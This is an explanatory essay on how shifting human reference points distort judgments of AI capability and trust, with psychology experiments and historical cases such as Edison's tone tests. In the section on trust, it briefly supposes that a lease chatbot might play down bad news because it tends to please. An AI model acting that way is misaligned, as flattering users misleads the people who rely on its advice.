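# How shifting human baselines distort judgments of AI capability and trustworthiness

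## How a reference point enters a judgment

People judge an AI system against a reference point, the level of performance they have in mind when they look at its output. That level may come from other systems they have used, what they expected, or their idea of what a competent person would do. It shifts as they gain experience, so an unchanged system can come to look better or worse.

Suppose a tenant in 2023 pastes a clause from a lease into a chatbot and asks what it means. The tenant likes the four-paragraph answer enough to save it. In 2026, after years of using newer assistants daily, the same tenant rereads the answer and rejects it as padded and vague about the one date that matters. This is called evaluation drift, a change over time in how people judge something that has not itself changed.

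Both times the tenant made an absolute judgment, a verdict on one thing by itself, such as "good" or "4 out of 5". The judge has to supply the standard for an absolute judgment, and the tenant's standard rose between 2023 and 2026. If a friend had shown the tenant a second answer from 2023 beside the saved one and asked which was better, the tenant would have made a comparative judgment, in which each answer is the standard for the other. A voter who looks at two answers and says "both are bad" is still judging absolutely, because neither answer met some standard outside the pair.

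### Two meanings of "human baseline"

In arguments about AI, "human baseline" often means the evaluator's own idea of what a person could do. An evaluator who thinks any decent lawyer would have spotted a break clause in a contract marks a chatbot down for missing it. That expectation is a reference point, and it can differ between evaluators or change in one evaluator from year to year.

Testers use the same phrase for a measured human baseline, the score that people get on a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to obtain one and compare AI with people across ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Testers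 would then report what percentage of these adults the system outperforms.

Even with a measured baseline, people can disagree about what counts as "human-level". A system above the sample's median has matched at least half the people in it, and one at the 99th percentile has matched almost all of them, but a headline writer could use the term for either. Testing specialists instead of a general sample changes the baseline again. There is no record of the tenant's standard in 2023, but testers can write down changes like these, and good reporting rules require them to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks for the human performance statistics, a measure of their uncertainty, and any important differences between the test the people took and the one the AI took. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and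 justify any other comparison it offers.

### A model of the verdict

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study of blind votes on chatbots that did not change, reduce the act of judging to three quantities. A voter sees two answers, A and B, and perceives their quality as q_a and q_b. The voter also holds an acceptance threshold r, the quality an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. The rule is then:

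- if max(q_a, q_b) < r, the voter rejects both answers;
- otherwise the voter prefers A when q_a > q_b, and B when q_b > q_a.

Suppose answer A's score, q_a, is 60, answer B's score, q_b, is 50, and the voter's threshold, r, is 55. Only A is above the threshold, so it wins. If r rises to 65, the voter rejects both answers, although A is still ten points better than B.

That rejection could have several causes. The vendor may have lowered q_a by replacing the model behind a familiar name or changing its settings. Or the tenant may now be asking about a commercial lease, a harder task on which the same model writes a weaker answer. Neither explanation can apply to a saved file. In that case, the threshold may have risen, or the tenant may be reading more closely. A tenant who has learned to check dates and statutes sees flaws that were always there, so perceived quality drops from 60 to 52,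 below the unchanged threshold of 55.

When many people judge an answer, the share who reject it can change because the mix of judges changes, even if each judge's threshold stays the same. If half the judges have a threshold of 50 and half have a threshold of 70, half of them will reject an answer of quality 60. If enough of the lenient judges leave that they make up only a quarter of the group, the rejection rate rises to 75 percent.

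A vote records only the outcome, so it doesn't show whether the judge applied a higher threshold or looked more closely. Chen and colleagues count both as the judge becoming "pickier" and suggest that answers with known flaws could help distinguish them. The distinction matters little for many purposes, but it could matter a good deal to a company deciding whether its users have become more demanding or merely better informed.

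The model does not guarantee that rankings stay the same when the threshold rises. Suppose the stronger of two chatbots wins nine of ten easy questions and five of ten hard ones, or 70 percent overall. If voters raise their threshold until they reject both answers to every hard question, only the easy questions produce a winner, and the stronger chatbot's share of wins rises to 90 percent. Chen and colleagues instead base the case for stable rankings on L. L. Thurstone's 1927 psychological theory of comparative judgment. Under this theory, choosing between two things shown together requires no remembered standard, so a drifting standard should leave the choice largely unchanged, though only evidence can show whether it does.

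### Where the standard comes from

The verdict model takes r as given. Two older theories describe how experience might set it.

The psychologist Harry Helson developed adaptation-level theory from the 1930s onward. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces the theory from its first use, explaining color vision, into psychology and eventually economics. The theory's central claim is that a person's experiences with a given kind of thing combine into one neutral point, the adaptation level. People judge new things by whether they fall above or below that point. The adaptation level reflects the items being judged, the background against which they appear, and the judge's memories.

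For physical quantities such as weight or brightness, Helson assumed that sensation follows the logarithm of the stimulus. The adaptation level is then a weighted average of logarithms, converted back:

log(AL) = v₁ log(x₁) + v₂ log(x₂) + … + vₙ log(xₙ), with weights v that add up to 1.

A study of age shows the role of memory in judgment. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) describes how Rethlingshafer and Hinckley asked people in 1963 at what age an adult is neither young nor old. Children of about ten put it at 36 on average, college students at 41 and people in their seventies at about 49. Rethlingshafer and Hinckley could fit these answers by averaging each group's own age with the ages in the questionnaire.

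Suppose a judge has seen chatbot answers of quality 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 and weights them equally. The judge's adaptation level, the geometric mean of those scores, is about 42, so an answer of 60 looks good. A second judge who has seen answers of 50, 60, 80, 90 and 100 has an adaptation level of about 74, so the same answer looks poor.

Allen Parducci thought that a single neutral point threw away too much. In range-frequency theory, which Parducci proposed in 1965 as an alternative to Helson's, a judge keeps a sense of the whole distribution and strikes a compromise between two ways of placing an item in it. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the rule as

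J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the range value, which is how far the item lies between the worst thing in the context and the best. F is the frequency value, which is based on the item's rank. If n items are ranked starting from 1 for the worst, F = (rank − 1)/(n − 1). The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is typically near 0.5 in experiments. J also runs from 0 to 1, so the rating on a five-point scale is 1 + 4J.

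For the judge whose context runs from 20 to 70, an answer of quality 60 has a range value of (60 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 0.8. It ranks fourth from the bottom of five, which gives a frequency value of 3/4 = 0.75. The average of the two values is 0.775, which corresponds to a rating of 4.1. The table also includes the judge with the stronger context and shows the effect of adding one excellent answer to the weaker context.

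| Qualities in the judge's context | R | F | J | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 4.1 |
| 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 3.2 |
| 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 1.9 |

One new answer at the top costs the old one almost a full point, mostly because it stretches the range.

Parducci tested the rule by having participants turn over cards to win a few cents at a time and rate each win from 1 to 7. In one group, wins ranged from 1 to 21 cents and large ones were common; in the other, they ranged from 7 to 27 cents and small ones were common. Winnings averaged 14 cents in both groups, but the first group was happier, with a mean rating of 4.5 compared with 3.4. Parducci then calculated that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins would lower its mean rating to 4.0, because every win below 30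 cents would sit lower in the range. Readers who have seen a new flagship model make the previous one seem less impressive will recognize the pattern, though the 4.0 rating is a prediction and the experiment involved only small sums.

Helson and Parducci agree on which way better experience pushes a judgment but disagree about the details. Birnbaum and Rouvere ran two experiments that bear on this disagreement. In the first, they showed 325 people a list of 22 salaries for the same job and asked how satisfied they would be with each. Two versions of the list had the same highest and lowest salaries, but $46,000 ranked 14th from the bottom in one and 9th in the other. People were more satisfied with $46,000 where it ranked 14th, even though the average salary was slightly higher in that version. Helson's theory, in which people compare salaries with an average, predicts that they would have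 been no more satisfied. The second experiment kept the ranks of 13 salaries fixed and changed only the highest and lowest salaries on the list. Satisfaction still changed, so rank alone cannot explain the judgments either. Of the six theories that Birnbaum and Rouvere compared, only range-frequency theory accounted for both results.

Their data also suggest that a judge's context is hard to control. They excluded 104 of the 325 people in the first experiment for unusual answers, including 34 who gave every salary the lowest rating and 14 who gave every salary the highest. Some wrote that nobody could live on such pay, others that it was unbelievably high. A list of 22 numbers did not override what these people already knew about money. Others objected instead that equal work deserved equal pay. A few practice items may likewise fail to reset the baseline of a rater who has spent a year using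 the best available model.

### Contrast and anchoring

Both theories describe contrast, in which a high reference point makes people rate something lower and a low one makes them rate it higher. Anchoring has the opposite effect. An initial value, even an uninformative one, pulls a later estimate towards itself.

In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

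The starting value can also come from a person's own incomplete calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

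The anchoring effect is much better established than its cause. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect in general to insufficient adjustment, but psychologists still argue about that explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from the anchor. A rival explanation is that an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their view of the object. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports evidence against this, because anchors still moved estimates after twelve intervening questions that used other values on the same scale.

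Whether a comparison produces contrast or anchoring can depend on its form. In *Connecting the dots*, Imhoff and Barker (2023) had people estimate the number of dots in a picture, always about 500, next to a second picture with up to 400 more or fewer. When people saw only the second picture, a fuller one made their estimates lower. When they also saw its exact dot count printed underneath, a fuller one made their estimates higher, though this effect leveled off once the gap between the pictures reached about 300 dots. The reversal appeared again in a final experiment that randomly assigned 650 people to see the printed count or not. People's estimates also moved toward their own previous answers.

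Judging dots is very different from judging legal advice, and nobody in these experiments judged an AI. Still, the result suggests why news of a stronger system might either lower or raise a user's estimate of an older one. A user who reads the stronger system's answers can compare the old assistant's work with them, and the old assistant may look less competent than it is. A user who only hears that "AI" now scores 95 percent on a bar exam may start from that figure and guess too high for the assistant on their phone. Low reference points work the same way. Years of automated telephone menus can make a mediocre chatbot seem brilliant by contrast, while one memorable blunder in the first week can keep a user's estimate of its accuracy low long after a better version has arrived. When the comparison is with people, human projection adds another source of error, because users predict an AI's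 performance from features, such as difficulty, that predict a person's.

### From competence to trust

Knowing how competent a system is does not settle whether to trust it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarizes a 1995 account by Mayer and colleagues that divides trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is competence in a given domain, benevolence is goodwill towards the person deciding whether to trust, and integrity is adherence to principles that person accepts. A perceived shortfall in any one of them can weaken trust. The lease chatbot might read every clause correctly and still play down the bad news because it tends to please. In their work on testing, Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Their human baselines cover the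 ten faculties, and they leave a full account of propensities to other work.

A shift in the reference point for competence need not change trust by the same amount. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied what an AI assistant built into an online platform displayed about itself. Showing three functions made people see the assistant as more multifunctional, but no other main effect of the displays remained significant after statistical correction across the six outcomes. People who thought the assistant was more intelligent also rated its ability, integrity and benevolence higher. However, the researchers measured these opinions at the same time, so the association doesn't show that seeing the assistant as intelligent made people trust it more.

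Unlike satisfaction, trust can also be right or wrong. Lee and See, whose work on automation the same 2025 review describes, call trust well calibrated when it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. The tenant's change of heart could be an improvement by that measure. If the 2023 answer was vague about the date all along, the tenant trusted it too much in 2023 and judges it more accurately in 2026. If the answer was sound, the new standard has led the tenant to dismiss good advice.

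## Laboratory experiments on shifting categories

The tenant judged one saved answer, but a paralegal who checks AI summaries of leases all day judges many, and bad ones become rarer as the software improves. Psychologists have studied how people apply a category when its clear examples become rare, mostly using colored dots, faces and medical images.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots for half a second each and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The colors ran from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the blue share stayed at 50 percent for 200 dots, then dropped in steps to 6 percent by dot 351 and remained there.

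By the last 200 dots, students in the second group called some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix labeled the dots almost exactly as they had at the start, so tiredness or practice cannot explain the change. Levari and colleagues named the effect prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that a category widens when its clear examples become rare.

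| Study | Items | People analyzed | Trials | Share of target items | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | First test |
| 2 | Dots | 39 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | Warning that blue dots would become rarer |
| 3 | Dots | 91 | 800 | 50% to 6% | Instruction to stay consistent, with or without pay |
| 4 | Dots | 37 | 800 | 50% to 6% | Sudden drop for some people |
| 5 | Dots | 22 | 1,000 | 6% to 50% | Blue dots became more common |
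| 6 | Faces | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | "Is this person a threat?" |
| 7 | Research proposals | 84 | 240 | 33% to 4% | "Should researchers be allowed to do this?" |

The category widened in every study except the fifth, where it narrowed, as the theory predicts. A sudden drop had about the same effect as a gradual one, and a warning did not prevent the change.

In the third study, asking students to be consistent did not reduce the shift, but adding a cash prize reduced it without eliminating it. Some students were told to label a dot the same way if they saw it again, and some of these could also win $10 for being among the five most consistent participants. Levari and colleagues report the size of the shift as curves and model coefficients, not as a percentage of relabeled dots. Compared with the steady group, the coefficient was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and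 15.3 with the instruction and the prize. A larger or more certain reward might have reduced the shift further.

Of these materials, the research proposals are the most similar to written AI output. Levari and colleagues first had several hundred online raters score short proposals for experiments, then sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

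Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. As Levari and colleagues point out, a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. An error in a lease summary is more like the assault case, because a wrong date is equally wrong however often errors occur.

### When people learn whether they were right

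Research on airport screening and radiology had long suggested the opposite. People searching for rare targets tend to miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, notes that cancer might appear on only 0.5 percent of images in breast cancer screening. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

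Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference came from whether people were told if each answer was right. They analyzed data from 51 online participants who judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent after the first 200 dots. Without feedback, people became more likely to call a given dot blue when blue dots were rare, as Levari's students had. With feedback, they became less likely to do so, including for some dots at the bluest end of the range.

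A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ran from bumpy to rounded, gave a similar result, except that people who started with the feedback condition showed no widening afterwards. They seemed to stay cautious in the next block, so a checker's recent training may matter as well as the current task.

Lyu and colleagues think people monitor different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, people can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and may suspect that they have become too strict. With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because there are few blue dots left to miss, so they become more reluctant to say "blue".

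### Moving the criterion

Signal detection theory describes both results as movements of a criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before saying yes. It separates the criterion from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. If H is the share of targets a person flags, F is the share of non-targets the person flags, and z converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve, then

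- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F);
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

A positive c means a bias towards "no", and a negative c a bias towards "yes".

Suppose we could measure how wrong each summary seems to the paralegal. Sound summaries average 0 and flawed ones average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the paralegal flags everything above 1, H is 84 percent, F is 16 percent, d′ is 2 and c is 0. Moving the cutoff to 0.5 or 1.5 changes c to −0.5 or +0.5 and leaves d′ at 2. The table shows the results for 1,000 summaries.

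| Flawed summaries | Cutoff | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Sound summaries flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 500 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 227 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 278 | 371 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 60 | 129 |

Without feedback, the paralegal sees the number of flags drop from 500 to 227, worries about missing things and lowers the cutoff to 0.5. The software now makes 80 percent fewer errors, but the number of flags is only 26 percent below its original level. A manager who counts flags would badly underestimate the improvement.

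With feedback, the paralegal learns that 143 of the 159 mistakes at the old cutoff were false alarms, and raises the cutoff to 1.5. Total mistakes fall to 91, but missed flaws almost double. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cutoff is about 2.1, where the paralegal would miss more than half the flaws. That would be a bad choice for a law firm if missing a break clause is far worse than rechecking a sound summary.

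The evidence for the criterion account is strong in visual search. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data.

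A moving criterion may not be the full explanation. Lyu and colleagues' participants responded faster at low prevalence when they had feedback, and sometimes missed unmistakable targets, which suggests that some people stopped looking carefully. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports that the mix of colors also changed how similar people thought the colors were, even when they didn't have to name a category.

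### How general is the widening?

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the widening is universal in human judgment. They cite studies by Devine and colleagues that found it in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. The evidence on men is more mixed than that. According to its title, the 2024 study they cite found that muscular bodies, but not thin ones, biased young men's judgments.

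Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network that processes items in sequence and retains some memory of earlier ones. Its training data began with an even mix of two categories, and then one became rare. In a test with an uneven mix, the network identified every item in the common category but only 61 percent of those in the rare one, the opposite of the widening seen in people. This shows that memory for a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. The result is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers trained the network to minimize errors against correct labels, so its situation was closer to that of Lyu's participants who received feedback. Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that other networks might behave differently.

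They find Parducci's range-frequency theory more promising, since an in-between dot ranks among the bluest when blue dots are rare. They cite a 2022 study in which Levari reduced or eliminated the widening by extending the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position.

The replication record is mixed:

- Lyu and colleagues reproduced the widening online with both dots and shapes, and the abstract on category differentiation reports two more successful experiments with color.
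- FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a call for replications on an open-research site, includes a comment from March 2026 by Lukas Roeseler, who reproduced the original analysis of the first dot study. A student Roeseler supervised failed to replicate that study with online participants, and Roeseler is looking for partners to try again.
- Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, failed in 2024 to replicate Devine and colleagues' finding about women's bodies. Its sample was 201 people, compared with 419 originally. The key coefficient was 0.53, down from 3.85, and not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking does not count this as strong evidence against the effect, because participants in the critical condition saw very few of the ambiguous bodies on which it was most likely to appear.

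Results are less consistent when the task has a clearer standard. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to find a letter T among Ls. When Ts were rare, the 106 people with feedback missed more of them, while the 98 without feedback raised more false alarms. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had participants look for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia, as the share of blast cells fell from 50 to 20 percent. Unlike Cox, they found no reliable shift without feedback among either 25 novices or 21 medical professionals. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell, though the professionals changed less.

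### Two predictions for people who check AI output

These experiments suggest that as AI errors become rarer, people checking AI output may either start to count smaller flaws as errors or overlook real errors. However, the experiments used dots and faces rather than AI output, and a lease summary is harder to judge than the color of a dot.

The first is more likely when checkers get no feedback on their judgments, do not know how common errors are, and are judging a vague category such as "misleading" or "unhelpful". Confidence may offer some protection. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a study of 81 people by Ammalainen and Eppinger, found that those who were more confident before targets became rare raised fewer false alarms afterwards, though this is only an association.

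Checkers are more likely to overlook real errors when they get immediate feedback or already know that errors are rare. This can happen even when the standard is clear, as with a wrong date or an invented citation. Most people who check AI output cannot get immediate feedback on every item, because that would require already having the right answers, but they may well know the error rate. A vendor that advertises 99 percent accuracy tells its customers' staff to expect almost no errors. A warning without numbers may not have this effect, since Levari's students widened their category even after hearing that blue dots would become less common.

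The same office, or even the same person, could have both problems. Our paralegal might flag more and more awkward phrasing while missing the occasional wrong rent figure.

The closest workplace evidence comes from people who label images to train AI. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students knew that only 10 percent of the cells in a block were blasts. The students received no feedback during the main task and missed 51 percent of the blasts on average. A majority vote among seven judgments missed even more, because most individual judgments of these cells were wrong.

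Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labeling app. In every condition, blasts made up 20 percent of the images that needed labels. Users received feedback only on other images mixed in with these, and either 20 or 50 percent of those were blasts. With the 20 percent mix, users missed well over a third of the blasts when they gave yes-or-no answers. The 50 percent mix reduced misses and increased false alarms. Since the mix of feedback images changed how users labeled the rest, an employer could unintentionally shift its checkers' criterion through its choice of training examples.

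Experiments with AI output have come close to testing the two predictions. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs. The formula above gives a criterion of about 0.7, a clear bias towards accepting the AI's output. The researchers did not vary how common errors were, so the bias may have had nothing to do with rarity.

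*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied the number of errors, but it measured how much people would bid to use the AI, not what they called an error. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people compared faces with advice from an AI, and in some conditions mismatched faces were rare. Performance fell steeply when the advice was wrong. However, the rare items were mismatched faces rather than AI errors, and people can compare faces without deciding whether the AI has made an error.

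People at work also choose how much to check, which most laboratory tasks do not allow. In a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents verified about 70 percent of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, while those who had seen errors checked more. If errors become so rare that few clinicians remember one, clinicians may miss the next error, whatever their criterion, because they never read the passage that contains it.

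## Historical reports of lifelike recordings and films

Levari's students widened a category in one sitting, and the tenant's standard rose over three years. Much of the evidence for changes over decades comes from what audiences and reporters wrote about recordings and films that people can still play. They often called these works lifelike, which surprises many readers today. A simple explanation is that early audiences had a low standard because they knew nothing better. A good test of this explanation is a series of concerts that Thomas Edison's phonograph company staged across the United States from 1915 to 1925.

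### How the company staged a tone test

In these concerts, known as tone tests, a singer performed beside a phonograph playing the same singer's record. The company wanted the audience to conclude that nobody could tell the two apart. Thompson (1995), in *Machines, Music, and the Quest for Fidelity*, reconstructs the tests from the company's archive and newspaper reviews. The records were Diamond Discs, which Edison introduced in 1913. They were acoustic recordings, made without a microphone. The singer sang into a horn, and the force of the sound cut the groove.

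The company sponsored more than 4,000 tests between 1915 and 1920, with a total audience of two million, according to an undated clipping in its archive. Its contracts required a local dealer to find a hall where "high-class artists" usually appeared, mail out invitations and deliver a $295 phonograph four hours early for inspection, with a spare in case it failed. The dealer also hired ushers and a "light man", and admission was free.

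The contralto Christine Miller sang for about 500 people at Symphony Hall in Boston on November 18, 1915. They heard her voice, then her record, and then the two alternating phrases. The *Boston Evening Transcript*'s reviewer sometimes found it difficult to tell them apart without watching her lips. The lights went down for the last piece, so nobody could see her lips.

Later singers left the stage while the lights were out. When the opera singer Marie Rappold appeared in Pittsburgh in 1919, a writer in the *Pittsburgh Post* felt "pretty sure" of knowing when she was singing in the dark, until the lights came up and she was not on the stage. The soprano Gladys Rice recalled in an interview with Paolucci (1977, *Edison as Record Producer*) that she sang in complete darkness so that listeners had to judge by ear.

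The company always announced that listeners could not tell the recording from the live performer. *6,000 Teachers Hear Astounding Triumph of Phonograph's New Art*, a 1920 advertisement in The Etude, described a test in the Albany armory at which the baritone Mario Laurenti stopped singing and "the human ear could not tell". After a 1921 concert in Walla Walla, Washington, the company announced in the local paper that the test had "Proved!" there was "No Difference!"

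### What the newspapers reported

Many newspapers agreed with the company, and some used its own words. Thompson found almost identical accounts of Rappold's concert in several Pittsburgh papers. Two years later, the same copy appeared in a report of Helen Clark's concert in Stanwood, Washington. The editor seems to have forgotten to adapt it, since the report described Clark's voice as coming "from the rear of the auditorium (or behind the scenes)". One of the matching articles Thompson cites is the *Pittsburgh Post* piece whose writer was "pretty sure" until the lights came up, so a press agent may have written the best-known confession of having been fooled.

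Reviewers who clearly listened for themselves disagreed. When the soprano Anna Case sang at Carnegie Hall in 1920, the *New York Evening Telegraph*'s critic thought her tone was slightly better than the record's, but that the record had more style because Case was too busy keeping up with it. The *New York Tribune*'s reviewer mocked Rappold's 1916 concert in the same hall, calling the phonograph a "dumb and unresponsive machine", but conceded that the audience enjoyed guessing who was singing. According to a short account by Recording History, some listeners could easily tell the difference and were impressed anyway.

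Others seem to have come mainly for the singers. In Montesano, Washington, a headline said the audience had found the re-creation of the human voice perfect, but the article below it described them calling the singers back for several encores without the phonograph. Marie Morrisey, who toured for the company, said of her small-town audiences, "I'm the greatest artist some of these towns have ever heard".

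### Did a low standard fool the listeners?

A tone test asked listeners to compare the machine with a singer standing next to it, so their low standard for recordings should have mattered much less than it would for a record played alone. They also knew how an unamplified voice sounded. *Is It Live or Is It Edison?*, McKee's post on a Library of Congress blog, repeats an argument by Greg Milner, who wrote a history of recorded sound, that people today are surrounded by amplified and recorded music and mostly have never heard an acoustic performance in a concert hall.

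The staging explains more. Case said in 1972 that at Carnegie Hall she gave her voice "the same quality as the machine so they couldn't tell". She was looking back 52 years, but the *Transcript*'s reviewer had noticed something similar in 1915, praising Miller's skill in adjusting the power of her voice to the record. McKee cites another historian, David Morton, who says Edison chose singers for their ability to imitate their own recordings. Edison also made his artists sing without vibrato, which removed one thing listeners might have compared.

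The company chose the sounds as carefully as the singers. Women's voices, violins and flutes fell in the range that acoustic recording captured best, Thompson explains in *Is It Real Or Is It A Machine?*, a shorter version of her history published in Invention & Technology. A trombone, a piano or an orchestra would have been far less convincing. The company also treated its stage discs to keep them from wearing down and becoming noisy.

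In a review of Milner's book in American Scientist (2009), Brian Hayes points out that the record played without a break while the singer stopped and started. The singer therefore had to match the record, including what Milner calls the "pinched" quality it gave to voices. A thin recording sounds less thin when the singer beside it thins her voice to match. McKee concludes that Edison had made the recording the baseline for judging the live performance.

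Listeners' experience may still have played a part. Someone who has never learned to notice a horn's resonance can miss it even with the singer standing there, just as the tenant missed the vague date in the lease answer. The discs were also very good for their time. Thompson considers them the peak of acoustic recording and warns against crediting imitation alone.

Modern reactions don't settle how much each of these mattered. A writer for TNT-Audio finds it surprising that most audiences reportedly could not tell the difference, and offers readers a recording of Edison's *Messiah* excerpts played on a 1918 phonograph of the kind the company usually chose for tone tests. Some 5,000 digital copies of Diamond Discs are also available online. *Listening to Diamond Discs*, an essay on that collection from the Discography of American Historical Recordings, describes their sound as rich and clear,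 but only in comparison with other records of the period. A person at a computer hears a transfer of an old, perhaps worn disc, with no singer in the room. Because these conditions differ from those of the Boston test, a different reaction today need not mean that people's standards have changed.

Similar demonstrations still succeeded in the 1970s, with much better equipment. Paolucci wondered how later generations would judge her contemporaries' hearing. Either listeners' standards had risen along with the equipment, or a well-run demonstration works on almost anyone.

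### Customers learned to judge "tone"

Phonograph buyers were less naive than the simple explanation requires. At a concert of Diamond Discs in Woodstock, Vermont, in 1914, someone played an old Edison cylinder and the audience burst out laughing. Edison's customers had once admired the machine that played such cylinders, so the laughter is an example of the contrast effect described in the opening section. A year later, an Edison society in Manchester wrote to complain that the records were not as good as the machines and demanded "some perfect stuff".

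The company and its rivals taught customers what to listen for. Around 1900 Edison's advertisements praised the phonograph's "sweet tone". A 1915 sales script had dealers say that "The Edison has no tone", since a machine with its own tone would distort every instrument it played. In a pamphlet two years later, the company blamed metal parts for a "machine like" sound and boasted of silk and cork. Thompson quotes a letter from around 1918 by Edward Buckley, an Edison owner who had visited a rival's shop and disliked the nasal high notes. Buckley explained that Edison's fibre diaphragm and silken cord removed the "metallic twang". He had learned this vocabulary from the company, but he was not simply gullible, since he had gone to hear the competition for himself.

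When Buckley called a record faithful, he was using a standard the seller had helped set. The standard changed again in the mid-1920s, when radio got people used to louder sound with more bass, and record companies adopted microphones. Victor, Edison's main competitor, advertised its new records in 1927 as "Vivid! Lifelike!" and likened the old ones to the "horseless carriage". The phonograph historians Oliver Read and Walter Welch nonetheless thought Diamond Discs sounded better than many of the electric machines that came next. If they were right, listeners stopped liking the old sound partly because their taste had changed, and only partly because they had heard something more accurate.

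### The audience that fled from a train

In a more famous story about naive audiences, people fled from a train pulling into a station on the screen when the Lumière brothers showed some of the first projected films in Paris. Loiperdinger (2004), in *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, found no report of a panic in the press of the time or in police files. The room was a café basement that held about 200 people, with steep stairs up to the street, so a stampede would almost certainly have injured someone and left a record.

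The dates are wrong too. The Lumière brothers showed no train film at their first commercial screening in December 1895, and Louis Lumière shot the version best known today in the summer of 1897. Loiperdinger has projected films with an original Lumière machine, which produces a heavily flickering picture about eight feet wide. The films were silent and black and white, and they lasted fifty seconds.

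Loiperdinger traces the story to a figure of speech, which later writers repeated as fact. In 1896 the scientist Félix Regnault wrote in a Paris magazine that the locomotive grew "as if it were going to crush the audience". He then complained about glaring spots, jittery scenes and abrupt endings, which suggests he had not mistaken the film for a real train. The Russian writer Maxim Gorky imagined the engine tearing through the hall, but then called it "but a train of shadows".

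Showmen and comedians helped spread the story of audiences panicking at films of trains. In New York, exhibitors posted paramedics with a stretcher at the door as a stunt. By 1901 the British filmmaker Robert Paul had made a comedy about a countryman who runs away from a filmed train. In 1916 a former projectionist, Gustav Schönwald, recalled audiences in Berlin fleeing their seats twenty years earlier. Schönwald had been there, but the joke had been circulating for at least fifteen years when he gave his account.

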